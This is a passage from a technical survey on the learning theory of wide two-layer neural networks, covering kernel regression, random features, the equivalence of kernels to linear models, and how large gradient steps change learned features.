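At widths much larger than n, the kernels differ mainly in how much regularization they contain. For ReLU, the ratio of the diagonal constant to the coefficient of XᵀX/d is 0.36 if only the output layer is trained, 0.68 if both layers are trained with output weights of variance one, and 1 if only the first layer is trained. With n/d = 3 and a noiseless linear target, the corresponding test errors are 0.028, 0.068 and 0.109 of the target's variance. The first-layer part of the NTK makes the prediction worse here because it adds regularization that is unnecessary for a noiseless target. If the noise is as strong as the signal, the order reverses, with errors of 0.35, 0.31 and 0.30.

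Without noise, the error at these widths comes only from the shrinkage that the built-in penalty causes, so it falls in proportion to (d/n)² for large n/d. With noise, it falls more slowly, in proportion to d/n.

### Does gradient descent follow the kernel formula?

Adlam and Pennington warn that the kernel formula may fail late in training when the width is not much larger than the sample size, because the NTK can then change. They study kernel regression and leave the discrepancy to later work, but they also trained ReLU networks by gradient descent, with n = 6000, d = 750 and noiseless labels, and averaged 20 runs. The test error peaked near Nd = n, where the width N is only eight neurons, and had a smaller bump at widths of order n. The trained networks' errors differed visibly from those of kernel regression, and the difference shrank as the width increased.

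The widest networks had the lowest error in most of their experiments. But in one simulation of kernel regression with noisy labels and an unusual activation function, the best number of parameters lay between n and n², so greater width is not always better when λ is fixed.

*Generalization of Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2020) proves that the kernel formula describes gradient flow at linear width in one case, where only the first layer is trained, the activations are smooth and the target is linear. If the initial weights are large enough, each weight moves so little relative to its starting size that training matches NTK regression, even though N is only proportional to n. The test error then does not depend on N, so there is no peak at N = n. The peak near Nd = n occurs at a constant number of neurons, which is outside the linear-width regime. The proof requires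 larger initial weights than are usual in practice, so it does not settle what happens with ordinary initialization.

The same paper shows that when the first-layer weights are initialized close to zero, the activation stays nearly linear throughout training, and the network ends up equivalent to least squares on the raw inputs. With noisy labels, the test error therefore peaks at n = d, as in linear regression, and again does not depend on the width.

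### An exact error compared with an upper bound

Arora and colleagues bounded the test loss of very wide ReLU networks with a trained first layer by √(2yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y/n) plus a smaller term. The first-layer formula above gives the exact error of regression with the same kernel. If we ignore the very large width that the bound's proof requires, comparing the two shows how much the bound overestimates the error when n is proportional to d.

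For random inputs of length one, the bulk of H∞ has the same spectrum as (XᵀX + I)/4. The largest eigenvalue of XᵀX is about (1 + √(n/d))², so the largest eigenvalue of H∞ stays bounded, at about 2.1 for n/d = 3. For any label vector y, yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y is at least ‖y‖² divided by this eigenvalue, so it grows in proportion to n. The n in the denominator of the bound cancels this growth. At n/d = 3, the bound is therefore at least 0.97 times the root-mean-square size of the labels, however simple the target is. Other kernels can have a few eigenvalues of order n, but this changes the conclusion only for labels that lie almost entirely along the corresponding eigenvectors.

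For a noiseless linear target, the Marchenko–Pastur equation gives the value of the bound. At n/d = 3, the bound is 1.36 label standard deviations, which is worse than always predicting zero. The exact root-mean-square error there is √0.109, or about 0.33 standard deviations. With more data, the bound falls roughly like √(8d/n) and drops below one standard deviation at about n = 7d. The exact error falls faster, like d/n. The bound guarantees an error of 0.33 standard deviations only at about 72 samples per dimension, while the exact error reaches that level at three.

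This comparison disadvantages the bound because the inputs are spread equally in all directions. Natural images share a few strong patterns, so their kernels have some very large eigenvalues, and real labels tend to align with the corresponding eigenvectors. When Arora and colleagues replaced a growing share of the labels in image datasets with random ones, their bound closely followed the trend of the measured test error. Unlike the exact formula, the bound doesn't require a model of how the labels arise.

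Many bounds on test error rely on uniform convergence, which means bounding the largest gap between test and training error over a whole set of models that includes the trained one. Yang, Bai and Mei (2021), in *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models*, calculated this largest gap exactly, so any looseness comes from the method rather than from careless inequalities. Their set contains all output weights whose squared length is at most a fixed multiple, such as 1.5, of the squared length of the smallest weights that fit the data. They also calculated the largest test error among the members that fit the training data perfectly.

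The table shows how the three quantities scale with n/d at widths much larger than n. With noisy labels, the noise variance is subtracted.

| Quantity | Noiseless labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap over the whole set | (n/d)^(−1/2) | (n/d)^(1/2) |
| Largest error among perfect fits | (n/d)^(−1) | Constant |
| Actual test error | (n/d)^(−2) | (n/d)^(−1) |

With noisy labels, quadrupling the data cuts the excess error to a quarter but doubles the uniform convergence bound. The bound grows because fitting noise requires larger weights. The squared length of the smallest weight vector that fits the data perfectly grows in proportion to n/d, so the set of models grows faster than the additional data can constrain it. Restricting the set to perfect fits keeps the bound from diverging, but the bound still does not show that the excess error goes to zero.

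Yang and colleagues found the exponents by fitting straight lines to numerical values of their formulas on logarithmic axes, and the formulas rely on some unproved assumptions about random matrices. The two bounds do correctly describe the effect of width, since both approach their large-width limits at a rate of d/N, as the actual error does.

### Adding derivatives to the training data

Later work has applied the same kind of analysis to other training methods, such as Sobolev training, which fits the target's derivatives as well as its values. Scientists use this method when a simulator or instrument supplies derivatives, for example to learn the forces between atoms. In *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models*, Fisher, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated the method's test error at linear width for single-index targets, when the data include derivatives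 along k randomly chosen directions.

Each sample now imposes 1 + k conditions on the output weights, so the interpolation threshold should move from N = n to N = (1 + k)n. Fisher and colleagues do find that the peak shifts. Whether derivatives help therefore depends on the width. A network near the old threshold can benefit greatly because the peak has moved away from it. Otherwise, the gains are mostly limited to networks too small to fit their data. In an example with ReLU, noiseless data and one derivative per sample, training on the derivatives slightly improved a very wide network's predictions of the target's derivatives but worsened its predictions of the target's values.

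This error remains random even in the limit, unlike the others in this section, because it depends on how well the chosen directions happen to align with the target's. The derivation is not a complete proof, because it uses the replica method and a version of Gaussian equivalence that is supported partly by numerical evidence. With 100 input dimensions, the predicted averages and spreads agreed with those from 1000 simulated runs.

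## Why fixed features learn only the linear part when n is proportional to d

The exact error curves for fixed features mainly describe linear targets. If the inputs are isotropic (they vary equally in all directions) and n is proportional to d, ridge regression on fixed features learns only the linear part of a nonlinear target, however wide the network is.

### The linear-predictor bound

Any target f\* is the sum of a constant, a linear part, and a nonlinear remainder that is uncorrelated with both. Ba and colleagues combined several earlier results into one lower bound. For isotropic Gaussian inputs and a single-index target, the test error in the linear-width limit is at least the variance of the nonlinear remainder, for every ridge penalty λ > 0. The bound applies to regression with

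- the conjugate kernel at initialization,
- the first-layer part of the NTK at initialization,
- any kernel that is a smooth function of the inner product or the distance between two inputs.

They state the result informally, for activations with mean zero, a nonzero linear part and three bounded derivatives.

The variance of the remainder is also the error of the best linear predictor, so none of these methods can beat that predictor. If the target is a single ReLU neuron, max(0, u·x), they leave at least 27% of its variance unexplained. If it is |u·x|, which has no linear part, they do no better than always predicting the mean.

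The samples contain enough information to learn more than the linear part. The target |u·x| has only d unknown numbers, the coordinates of u, so a method designed for such targets could estimate them from a few samples per dimension. Training the first layer can also help, and for some targets one large gradient step is enough to beat the bound.

### Too many quadratic coefficients

A quadratic function of d inputs has a coefficient for every square and every product of two different inputs, which makes d(d+1)/2 coefficients of degree two. With d = 500, that is 125,250 coefficients, far more than the number of samples if n is 4000. More generally, Misiakiewicz and Montanari count about dᵏ/k! coefficients of degree k.

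When n is proportional to d, there may be enough samples to learn one particular quadratic target, but fixed features cannot favour that target over others. Whatever the penalty, kernel ridge regression makes predictions of the form Σⱼ αⱼ K(x, xⱼ), with one coefficient αⱼ per training sample. The quadratic part of the prediction is therefore a combination of n functions, which span at most n of the roughly d²/2 available dimensions.

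If the inputs are uniform on a sphere and the initial weights have no preferred direction, this n-dimensional space has no preferred direction either. On average, it therefore captures the same share of every purely quadratic target, at most about n/(d²/2). With n = 4000 samples and d = 500, that limit is about 3.2%, even with the best coefficients αⱼ for the target. When n is proportional to d, the share goes to zero as d grows, and it is even smaller for targets of higher degree.

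This bound does not depend on the width N, so it also applies to the polynomially wide networks in NTK proofs. The test-error guarantee of Arora and colleagues is consistent with this. For the target (β·x)², scaled to be of order one, the guaranteed error is small only when n is much larger than d². For the conjugate kernel, the captured share is also at most about N/(d²/2), because the predictions are combinations of N neurons.

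### How the nonlinear part of a kernel becomes a ridge penalty

The infinite-width conjugate kernel reduced to a multiple of XᵀX plus a multiple of the identity, and a similar approximation holds for other kernels. Let the inputs have length √d, and consider a kernel K(x, x′) = h(x·x′/d) with a smooth function h. For two different samples, t = x·x′/d is of order 1/√d, so the first terms in the expansion of h(t) around zero dominate. The quadratic term adds a small constant to every entry, plus deviations that form a matrix with a norm of order √n/d, which vanishes. On the diagonal t equals 1, and the whole function contributes. The kernel matrix is therefore close to

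K ≈ c₀I + c₁11ᵀ + c₂XᵀX/d,

where 1 is the vector of n ones, c₂ = h′(0), c₁ = h(0) + h″(0)/(2d), and c₀ = h(1) − h(0) − h′(0). The constant c₀ is the sum of all the expansion coefficients of degree two and higher.

El Karoui proved this approximation in 2010 for kernels that depend only on inner products or distances. *Kernel Methods and Multi-layer Perceptrons Learn Linear Models in High Dimensions* (Sahraee-Ardakan, Emami and colleagues, 2022) extended it to kernels that may also depend on the lengths of the inputs, including the NTK of fully connected networks.

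The term c₀I provides the same kind of self-induced regularization as in random features regression. It also allows the kernel to fit arbitrary labels, because it affects each training sample separately. It doesn't contribute at a new input x, where the kernel values are close to c₁ + c₂ x·xⱼ/d, so the prediction is nearly linear in x. Misiakiewicz and Montanari describe the fitted function as a smooth part plus narrow spikes at the training points. The spikes reproduce the noise and the nonlinear part of the training labels, and have almost no effect elsewhere.

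Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues proved that the predictions of kernel ridge regression and linear ridge regression converge to each other at a random new input, provided the linear model has penalty d(c₀ + λ)/c₂ on its weights and (c₀ + λ)/c₁ on its intercept. With suitable scaling, the two models also agree after every step of gradient descent, so the kernel model learns nothing nonlinear even if training stops early.

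### NTK regression as polynomial regression

Montanari and Zhong proved a version of this result for finite-width networks and larger sample sizes. They studied regression with the first-layer part of the NTK, for inputs uniform on a sphere and any target with finite variance. Suppose that n is much larger than d^ℓ and much smaller than d^(ℓ+1) for a whole number ℓ, and that Nd exceeds n by a factor that is a power of log(Nd). Then NTK regression with penalty λ has nearly the same test error as polynomial regression of degree ℓ with penalty λ + v. The polynomial model uses the infinite-width kernel without its terms above degree ℓ, and v is the variance of the part of σ′(g) with degree ℓ or higher.

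Up to logarithms, the difference between the two errors is at most of order

√(n/(Nd)) + √(n/d^(ℓ+1)).

The first term comes from the finite width and the second from dropping the higher degrees. The theorem covers n proportional to d, with ℓ = 1, but not n proportional to d², d³ and so on.

When ℓ = 1 and the target is linear, the equivalent problem is to minimize

(1/d) Σⱼ (yⱼ − β·xⱼ)² + λ_eff‖β‖², with λ_eff = (λ + Var σ′(g)) / (E σ′(g))².

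For ReLU with no explicit penalty, λ_eff is (1/4)/(1/2)² = 1, the ratio given earlier for training only the first layer.

Take n = 4000, d = 500, a linear target with ‖β‖ = 1, and noise of variance 0.25. Let m be the normalized trace (1/d) tr(XXᵀ/d + λ_eff I)⁻¹. The Marchenko–Pastur equation for this matrix is

m = 1 / ( λ_eff + (n/d)/(1 + m) ).

With λ_eff = 1 and n/d = 8, it becomes m² + 8m − 1 = 0, so m = √17 − 4 ≈ 0.1231. The test error also involves the trace of the squared inverse, m₂, which is minus the derivative of m with respect to λ_eff. Differentiating the equation gives

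m₂ = (m + m²)/(8 + 2m) ≈ 0.0168.

The two parts of the test error are then

- squared bias: λ_eff² m₂ ≈ 0.017,
- variance: 0.25 × (m − λ_eff m₂) = 0.25 × 0.1063 ≈ 0.027.

The total error is about 0.043. Ordinary least squares on the raw inputs would give an error of 0.25 × 500/3500 ≈ 0.036, and ridge regression with the best penalty, which is 0.25 here, would give 0.034. The network does slightly worse than linear regression on this task because its nonlinearity acts as a ridge penalty four times larger than the best one, and an explicit penalty would only add to it.

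Montanari and Zhong simulated data of this kind with 10 to 1000 neurons and several penalties, and found that NTK regression closely matched linear regression with the corresponding λ_eff. The match is closer than the proof guarantees. At 1000 neurons, the two terms in the bound are about 0.09 and 0.13 even without constants and logarithms, so both exceed the predicted error.

A nonlinear part in the target raises the error much more. Suppose the target also has a quadratic component of variance 0.25. According to the formula in Misiakiewicz and Montanari's lectures, this component adds its full variance to the error because the model cannot learn it, and it also acts as extra label noise. The error rises by 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.1063 ≈ 0.28, to about 0.32. The random nonlinear part of the targets enters Mei and Montanari's formula for random features in the same way.

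### Is the limit too simple?

Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues summarize their first theorem as "Kernel regression offers no gain over linear models". But nonlinear models clearly do better than linear ones in many practical applications, so the researchers conclude that the usual assumptions, that the inputs fill the whole space and n is proportional to d, poorly describe the data on which kernels and networks succeed.

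A simulation in 1500 dimensions supports this. The labels came from a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, plus noise. NTK regression and the equivalent linear model had almost identical test errors. A trained network with 20,000 hidden neurons had a test error close to theirs, so, as in the theory, a large width did not help.

For some targets, no method can beat linear prediction. Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues proved this for targets drawn at random from a Gaussian process, such as the function computed by an infinitely wide network with random weights. When n is proportional to d, linear ridge regression with the right penalty reaches the Bayes-optimal error on these targets. The nonlinear part of such a target is spread over so many coefficients that a method can learn almost nothing about it from order d samples. They note that the result does not apply to targets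 built from a fixed number of neurons, for which nonlinear models can be much better than linear ones.

The criticism is convincing for fixed features and well-spread inputs, but it does not extend to trained features. It is also not specific to linear width, since an infinitely wide kernel degenerates in the same way. Within kernel theory, one can avoid the degeneracy either by letting n grow faster than d or by giving the inputs more structure.

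### Letting n grow as a power of d

On the sphere, all the degree-k components of a target have the same kernel eigenvalue, of order 1/dᵏ. (These are eigenvalues of the kernel as an operator on functions, before sampling.) Regression learns a component when n times its eigenvalue is large compared with the total penalty, which is λ plus the contribution of the higher degrees. It therefore learns the degree-k components once n is much larger than dᵏ.

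Misiakiewicz and Montanari show that if n lies between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), separated from both by a small power of d, the test error with a small enough penalty converges to the variance of the target's components above degree ℓ. No other kernel based on inner products does better. As n grows, the error falls in steps, sometimes with a peak near n = d^ℓ/ℓ!, where the model begins to fit a new degree. For d = 500, the quadratic step is near 125,000 samples and the cubic step near 21 million. These steps occur for the NTK of a fully connected network of any depth, so adding layers does not help.

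To learn a component of a given degree, the kernel must also contain that degree. Since max(0, z) = (z + |z|)/2, the odd part of a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms is always linear. Its kernels therefore cannot learn a cubic component at any sample size.

The width needed to learn the quadratic part depends on which layer is trained. With random features, N must grow like d², since N neurons capture at most a fraction N/(d²/2) of a quadratic target. Wen and colleagues found that Gaussian equivalence can fail in this regime. When they fit a quadratic target by ridge regression on all the quadratic features, the result is a multiple of the target plus an error spread over so many coefficients that it behaves like Gaussian noise. Regression with the NTK has Nd features, so a width of order d provides about as many features as there are quadratic coefficients. Optimal learning also requires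 on the order of d² samples when the target is itself a network with width proportional to d, because such a network has on the order of d² unknown weights.

If CIFAR-10 images were isotropic, a kernel trained on them could capture only about 1% of a quadratic target, so larger samples alone do not explain why kernels work on real data.

### Inputs with a few strong directions

Real inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. The theorems of Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues still hold under some inequality between directions, provided the largest eigenvalue of the input covariance stays bounded while the average eigenvalue is of order one. In their counterexample, which violates this condition, the inputs come from two Gaussian distributions in 2000 dimensions, each confined to a random 200-dimensional subspace. In that simulation, kernel regression with a quadratic kernel came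 close to the optimal error, and linear regression did worse.

A more systematic model uses Gaussian inputs whose variances σ₁, …, σ_d along the principal directions sum to 1, with σⱼ proportional to j^(−α). For these inputs, Wortsman and Loureiro (2025), in *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data*, determined the eigenvalues of kernels K(x, x′) = h(x·x′) up to constant factors. The eigenvalue for the product of directions i and j is of order σᵢσⱼ. The quadratic components of a target therefore no longer share one eigenvalue, and those along high-variance directions need fewer samples.

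The strongest quadratic components become learnable when n is on the order of the square of the effective dimension, which is the total variance divided by the largest variance. For α between 0 and 1, the effective dimension is of order d^(1−α). The table shows the values for d = 1000.

| α | Effective dimension | Its square | Growth of the square with d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (isotropic) | 1000 | 1,000,000 | d² |
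| 0.25 | 236 | 56,000 | d^1.5 |
| 0.5 | 62 | 3800 | d |
| 0.75 | 19 | 360 | d^0.5 |

If n is proportional to d, nonlinear learning therefore begins around α = 1/2. Below this value, the inner product between two inputs, divided by their squared length, is typically still of order 1/√d, as in the isotropic case.

Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro (2026) derived the exact limiting test error for polynomial kernels in *Learning between the peaks*. They assume that the target's coefficient for a product of directions i₁, …, iₘ is proportional to (i₁ ⋯ iₘ)^(−ω), so a large ω means the target depends mostly on the strong directions. When ω is above 1/2, a few leading directions carry nearly all the target's variance, and the kernel learns the target's degree-m part from about d^(m(1−α)) samples instead of dᵐ. If α = 0.6, a number of samples proportional to d is then enough to learn the linear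 and quadratic parts completely. When ω is below 1/2, most of the variance lies in the many weak directions, and the kernel still needs about dᵐ samples to learn the degree-m part.

Structured inputs therefore help only if the target depends on the directions in which the inputs vary most. For single-index targets, Rizzi and colleagues show that the effect of α depends on how closely the direction u aligns with them. They mention images and text as examples of data with power-law spectra, but their theorems assume Gaussian inputs and an infinite-width kernel. They do not give the error of a linear-width network on such data.

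In the isotropic case, the error from label noise peaks at sample sizes of order d, d², d³ and so on, where the kernel also begins to learn a new degree. For α between 0 and 1, the peaks stay at these sample sizes but shrink as α increases, while the kernel learns aligned targets from fewer samples.

When α > 1, the effective dimension stays finite as d grows. Wortsman and Loureiro proved that the kernel's eigenvalues then decay with the same exponent α as the variances of the inputs. If the target's coefficients decay fast enough, the bias falls smoothly as a power of n, as in classical kernel theory. But Rizzi and colleagues found that without a ridge penalty, the error from label noise settles at a nonzero constant that does not depend on n. With a fixed positive penalty, this error goes to zero.

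## How one or two large gradient steps change the features

A kernel method performs better when the inputs have a few high-variance directions and the target varies along them. When the inputs are isotropic, a gradient step on the first layer can have a similar effect, because it makes the neurons respond more strongly along a direction estimated from the labels. Ba and colleagues calculated the effect of one such step in the linear-width limit. Later papers cover larger steps and a second step.

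### One gradient step, then ridge regression

Ba and colleagues train the two layers separately.

1. The inputs are standard Gaussian vectors. The first-layer weight vectors start at random with length about one, and the output weights aᵢ start with variance 1/N. With the factor s = 1/√N, the initial output is close to zero.
2. The output weights stay fixed while W takes one gradient step, computed from n samples. The learning rate is η√N, where the √N cancels the factor s.
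3. W then stays fixed, and ridge regression fits new output weights to n fresh samples.

The fresh samples are independent of the new features, which makes the calculation much easier. Ba and colleagues compare this setup to pretraining a representation on one dataset and using it on another. In practice, all layers usually train together, on the same data and for many steps.

The procedure also gives the trained network twice as much data as the random features model it is compared with. This doesn't affect the comparison with the best linear predictor, because fixed features cannot outperform that predictor at any ratio n/d.

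### Why the gradient is nearly rank one

In the gradient step, neuron i moves by

η aᵢ · (1/n) Σⱼ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ)) σ′(wᵢ·xⱼ) xⱼ.

The initial output f(xⱼ) is negligible. The derivative σ′ has mean μ₁, the coefficient of the activation's linear part, plus a remainder that averages to zero. The mean moves neuron i by

η aᵢ μ₁ β̂, where β̂ = (1/n) Σⱼ yⱼxⱼ.

All neurons therefore move along the same direction β̂, by different multiples, and these movements form a matrix of rank one.

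The remainder of σ′ moves each neuron a similar distance, but the directions are nearly perpendicular to one another. With η of order one, each movement has length about 1/√N. A matrix with N rows of this length has a singular value of order one if the rows all point the same way, but if they are nearly perpendicular, all its singular values are only of order 1/√N. Ba and colleagues proved that the rank-one matrix matches the gradient up to a relative error of order (log n)²/√n, measured by the largest singular value.

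The vector β̂ is an estimate of the target's linear part. For a single-index target with direction u of length one, let t₁ = E[(u·x) y]. Then β̂ has expectation t₁u, and the random error from using n samples has a squared length of about (d/n)E[y²]. The squared cosine of the angle between β̂ and u therefore converges to

t₁² / ( t₁² + (d/n) E[y²] ).

For the noiseless target tanh(u·x) and n = 4d, this is 0.79. If the target has no linear part, t₁ is zero and β̂ contains almost no information about u.

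### The outlier in the weight matrix

After the step, the weight matrix is its initial value plus a rank-one matrix of size θ = ημ₁‖β̂‖. The initial singular values go up to 1 + √(N/d). For constant η, Ba and colleagues proved that an outlier separates from them if θ is greater than (N/d)^(1/4), and that it converges to

√( (1 + θ²)(N/d + θ²) ) / θ.

The corresponding singular vector partly aligns with u. Its squared cosine with u is that of β̂ multiplied by

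1 − (N/d + θ²) / ( θ²(1 + θ²) ).

If θ is below the threshold, there is no outlier, and the leading singular vector is unrelated to u. This is an example of the BBP transition, named after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. The other singular values stay the same in the limit.

For a tanh network and a tanh target with n = 4d and N = 2d, an outlier appears once η exceeds about 2.9. At η = 5, the outlier is at 2.78, the edge of the bulk is at 2.41, and the squared cosine with u is 0.57. With noisy labels, E[y²] must include the noise variance, which the formula printed by Ba and colleagues omits.

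In simulations, the conjugate kernel also has an outlier eigenvalue after the step, and the corresponding eigenvector correlates with the training labels. Ba and colleagues conjecture that Gaussian equivalence correctly predicts both the eigenvalue and this correlation.

### How large a step can be

Each neuron has length about one and moves by about η/√N. With constant η, each neuron's movement vanishes as N grows, but together these movements can produce an outlier in W. With η of order √N, each neuron moves by order one, and so does its input wᵢ·x on a new sample. If η grew faster than √N, wᵢ·x would diverge.

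Steps of order √N match the maximal-update scaling of Yang and Hu, which uses the largest learning rates that keep the activations bounded as the width grows. With the additional factor of √N, the overall learning rate is of order N, as the mean-field scaling requires. Some later papers report this overall rate, so they describe the same step as proportional to d.

### Constant steps improve the linear fit

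After a constant step, any two neurons share a small component along β̂, which changes their inner product by about 1/N. The inner product of two random neurons is already about 1/√d, so the neurons stay nearly perpendicular and Gaussian equivalence still holds. Ba and colleagues proved this equivalence for odd activations and any fixed number of constant steps, when the ridge regression uses fresh data. Ridge regression on the trained features therefore cannot predict better than the best linear predictor.

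The updated features improve on the initial ones. For a single step, Ba and colleagues derived the exact reduction in test error and showed that it is positive for every n/d, N/d and penalty λ, provided μ₁, t₁ and η are nonzero. This is probably because the features vary more along β̂ after the step, so ridge regression shrinks the linear part of the prediction less.

The reduction in error goes to zero as N/d goes to infinity. Ba and colleagues explain that very wide random features models already have a lower error, which leaves less room for improvement. With constant η, an analysis that assumes N is much larger than d would therefore miss this benefit of training.

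### Steps of order √N can beat linear prediction

When each neuron moves by order one, the hidden layer can represent nonlinear functions of u·x. Suppose β̂ is well aligned with u. After the step, the input to neuron i is approximately wᵢ·x + κᵢ(u·x), where wᵢ is its initial weight vector and κᵢ is proportional to aᵢ. Among neurons with nearly the same κᵢ, the terms wᵢ·x behave like independent standard Gaussians. The average output of these neurons is therefore close to

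E[ σ(κ(u·x) + g) ],

where the expectation is over a standard Gaussian g. This average is a nonlinear function of u·x.

Let τ be the smallest mean squared difference between the target and a function of this form, over all values of κ. For bounded activations and a suitable ridge penalty, Ba and colleagues proved that the test error is at most

10τ + C( √(τd/n) + d/n )

for some constant C, once n/d is large enough. They did not try to optimize the factor 10.

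If both the activation and the target are the error function erf, the average is erf(κ(u·x)/√3), which equals the target at κ = √3. At this κ, τ is zero, and the test error falls at least as fast as d/n. The best linear predictor has an error of about 0.040, or 8.6% of the target's variance, so the trained network beats it at large enough n/d. Ba and colleagues also proved that a tanh network beats linear prediction on a tanh target. They caution that this works only for certain pairs of activation and target, and that most single-index targets probably need more than one step.

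### Intermediate steps add one polynomial degree at a time

Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, studied steps of order N^α with α between 0 and 1/2. The step changes the input to neuron i by approximately ημ₁aᵢ(β̂·x). Expanding σ in powers of this change gives, for each degree k, a contribution to the features of

cₖ (ημ₁)ᵏ aᵢᵏ (β̂·x)ᵏ,

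where cₖ is the activation's Hermite coefficient of degree k.

Across n samples and N neurons, each of these contributions is a rank-one matrix. The n values of (β̂·x)ᵏ form a vector of length about √n. The N values of aᵢᵏ form a vector of length about N^(1/2 − k/2), because each aᵢ is about 1/√N. Together with the factor ηᵏ, the matrix has size

√n · N^(kα + 1/2 − k/2).

The initial features have singular values up to order √n, so the degree-k contribution stands out when the exponent of N is positive, which requires α > (k − 1)/(2k). Moniri and colleagues proved that the trained feature matrix equals the initial one plus these contributions, up to a negligible error.

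| α | Degrees with an outlier |
|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1/4 | 1 |
| Between 1/4 and 1/3 | 1 and 2 |
| Between 1/3 and 3/8 | 1 to 3 |
| Between 3/8 and 2/5 | 1 to 4 |

A degree appears only if the activation contains it, so an odd activation such as tanh adds no even degrees.

As α increases, the test error is constant within each of the first two ranges and drops at α = 1/4 if the target has a quadratic part. The drop is proportional to the variance of that part and to the fourth power of the cosine between β̂ and u. If the target has no linear part, the cosine is zero and neither of the first two outliers reduces the error.

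Moniri and colleagues compared two targets in simulations with n = 1000, N = 500 and d = 300. One was linear with noise, and the other replaced the noise with a quadratic part of the same variance. The errors for the two targets fell together as α increased to about 1/4 and then separated, as the theory predicts. But with n = 1000, α = 1/4 and α = 1/3 correspond to step sizes of 5.6 and 10, so the different regimes are hard to tell apart at realistic sizes.

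*How does feature learning reshape the function space?* (Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues, 2026) describes how such steps change the infinite-width kernel when the target has a linear part. The trained kernel is close to the initial kernel evaluated on inputs stretched along u by a factor of order N^α. In effect, the step gives isotropic inputs one strong direction, on which the target depends. For ReLU, the stretching mainly changes the kernel's constant and linear eigenfunctions, and mixes the constant one with a quadratic function of u·x.

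### Gaussian equivalence fails only along the learned direction

The first nonlinear degree appears at α = 1/4 because the neurons stop being nearly perpendicular there. Their shared component along β̂ changes their inner products by about η²/N = N^(2α−1), which exceeds the inner products' initial size of about 1/√d when α is above 1/4. The nonlinear parts of different neurons are then too strongly correlated to act as independent noise.

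*How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* (Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues, 2023) proved a weaker equivalence for steps of order √N. For a given projection z of the input onto the learned direction, the features still act like linear features plus noise in the remaining d − 1 dimensions, but the coefficients depend on z. The network can therefore learn only nonlinear functions of z and products of such functions with linear functions of the other coordinates.

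When the target is x₁ + x₁x₂, the network learns the direction of x₁ in one gradient step. Once x₁ is known, x₁x₂ is linear in x₂, so ridge regression can fit it. When the target is x₁ + x₂x₃, the network also learns the direction of x₁, but knowing x₁ doesn't make x₂x₃ linear. In simulations with d = 256, one step gave much lower test error than random features on the first target, but not on the second.

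The first target, x₁ + x₁x₂, also shows an advantage of linear width. A network with a bounded number of neurons needs two gradient steps to learn it, because it can use only the directions that its first layer has learned. With N proportional to d, one step is enough, because the many random neurons can still fit a linear function of the other directions.

With n proportional to d, the network learns at most one direction in one step, even if the target depends on several. A target's information exponent is the degree of the first nonzero term, after the constant, in its Hermite expansion. For example, |u·x| has information exponent 2. If the exponent is greater than one, the network learns nothing about the target in one step. Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues proved that aligning with a target of information exponent ℓ in a single step takes on the order of d^ℓ samples.

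### Exact test error for the largest steps

An upper bound such as the one by Ba and colleagues shows that a large step can help, but not by how much. Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step*, derived a formula for the test error itself. They replace the trained first layer with a random matrix plus a rank-one spike, and choose three numbers to match the network. If n₀ is the number of samples in the gradient step and all output weights start at 1/√N, these are

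- the strength of the spike, (η/√N) μ₁‖β̂‖, with ‖β̂‖² = t₁² + (d/n₀)E[y²],
- its cosine with the target direction, t₁/‖β̂‖,
- the squared length of each neuron without the spike, 1 + (η²/N)(d/n₀) Var(σ′(g)) E[y²].

The last number exceeds 1 because at this step size the part of the gradient that differs between neurons is no longer negligible compared with the initial weights.

One of their simulations used tanh for both the activation and the target, with N = d = 2000, η = 2.5√N and n₀ = 2.5d. The formulas give a cosine of about 0.84 and a spike strength of about 1.1, so the learned part of each neuron's input is about as large as the random part. The network's output, plotted against the input's projection on the target direction, closely followed the tanh after the gradient step but was a straight line without it.

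Cui and colleagues also show why one step usually leaves some error. Since all output weights start out equal, all neurons receive the same spike. Even with perfect alignment, the network's prediction as a function of z = u·x is then a combination of only two functions,

E[σ(g + rz)] and z·E[g σ(g + rz)],

where r is the strength of the spike. The test error is at least the squared distance between the target and the nearest such combination. If the initial output weights take k different values, up to 2k functions are available, so varied output weights help.

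The derivation uses the replica method and treats the part of the gradient that differs between neurons as isotropic noise. Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features*, proved the formula for odd activations and output weights whose initial values come from a finite set. Their proof requires n₀ to be at least of order d^(1+ε) for some positive ε, slightly more than linear width allows. If n₀ is proportional to d, they find that the noise is not isotropic, so the formula of Cui and colleagues is only an approximation, but it agrees closely with simulations of trained networks at d = 2000.

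The largest steps also change the bulk of the feature spectrum. For α below 1/2, a finite number of outliers appear and the bulk stays the same. As α approaches 1/2, the number of outliers grows without limit. At α = 1/2, Dandi, Pesce and colleagues found that the bulk changes shape, becoming wider and longer-tailed in their example. They suggest that some outliers have merged with it.

### What a second step adds

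Moniri and Hassani analyzed two steps on the first layer, of order N^(α₁) and N^(α₂), with both exponents below 1/2. At the second step, the input to each neuron already contains a multiple of β̂·x. When σ′ is expanded in powers of this multiple, the gradient is no longer nearly rank one. It contains the directions

β̂ₖ = (1/n) Σⱼ yⱼ (β̂·xⱼ)ᵏ xⱼ, for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

For k = 0, β̂ₖ is the same kind of estimate as in the first step. The matrix that adds β̂ₖ to the weights has size N^(α₂ − k(1/2 − α₁)), so it does not vanish as N grows if k is at most α₂/(1/2 − α₁). The number of new directions is the integer part of this ratio, up to a limit set by the degree of the activation. For α₁ = 0.3 and α₂ = 0.45, the ratio is 2.25, which gives two new directions. If α₁ + α₂ is below 1/2, there are no new directions, and two steps on the same data have the same effect as one step of size η₁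 + η₂.

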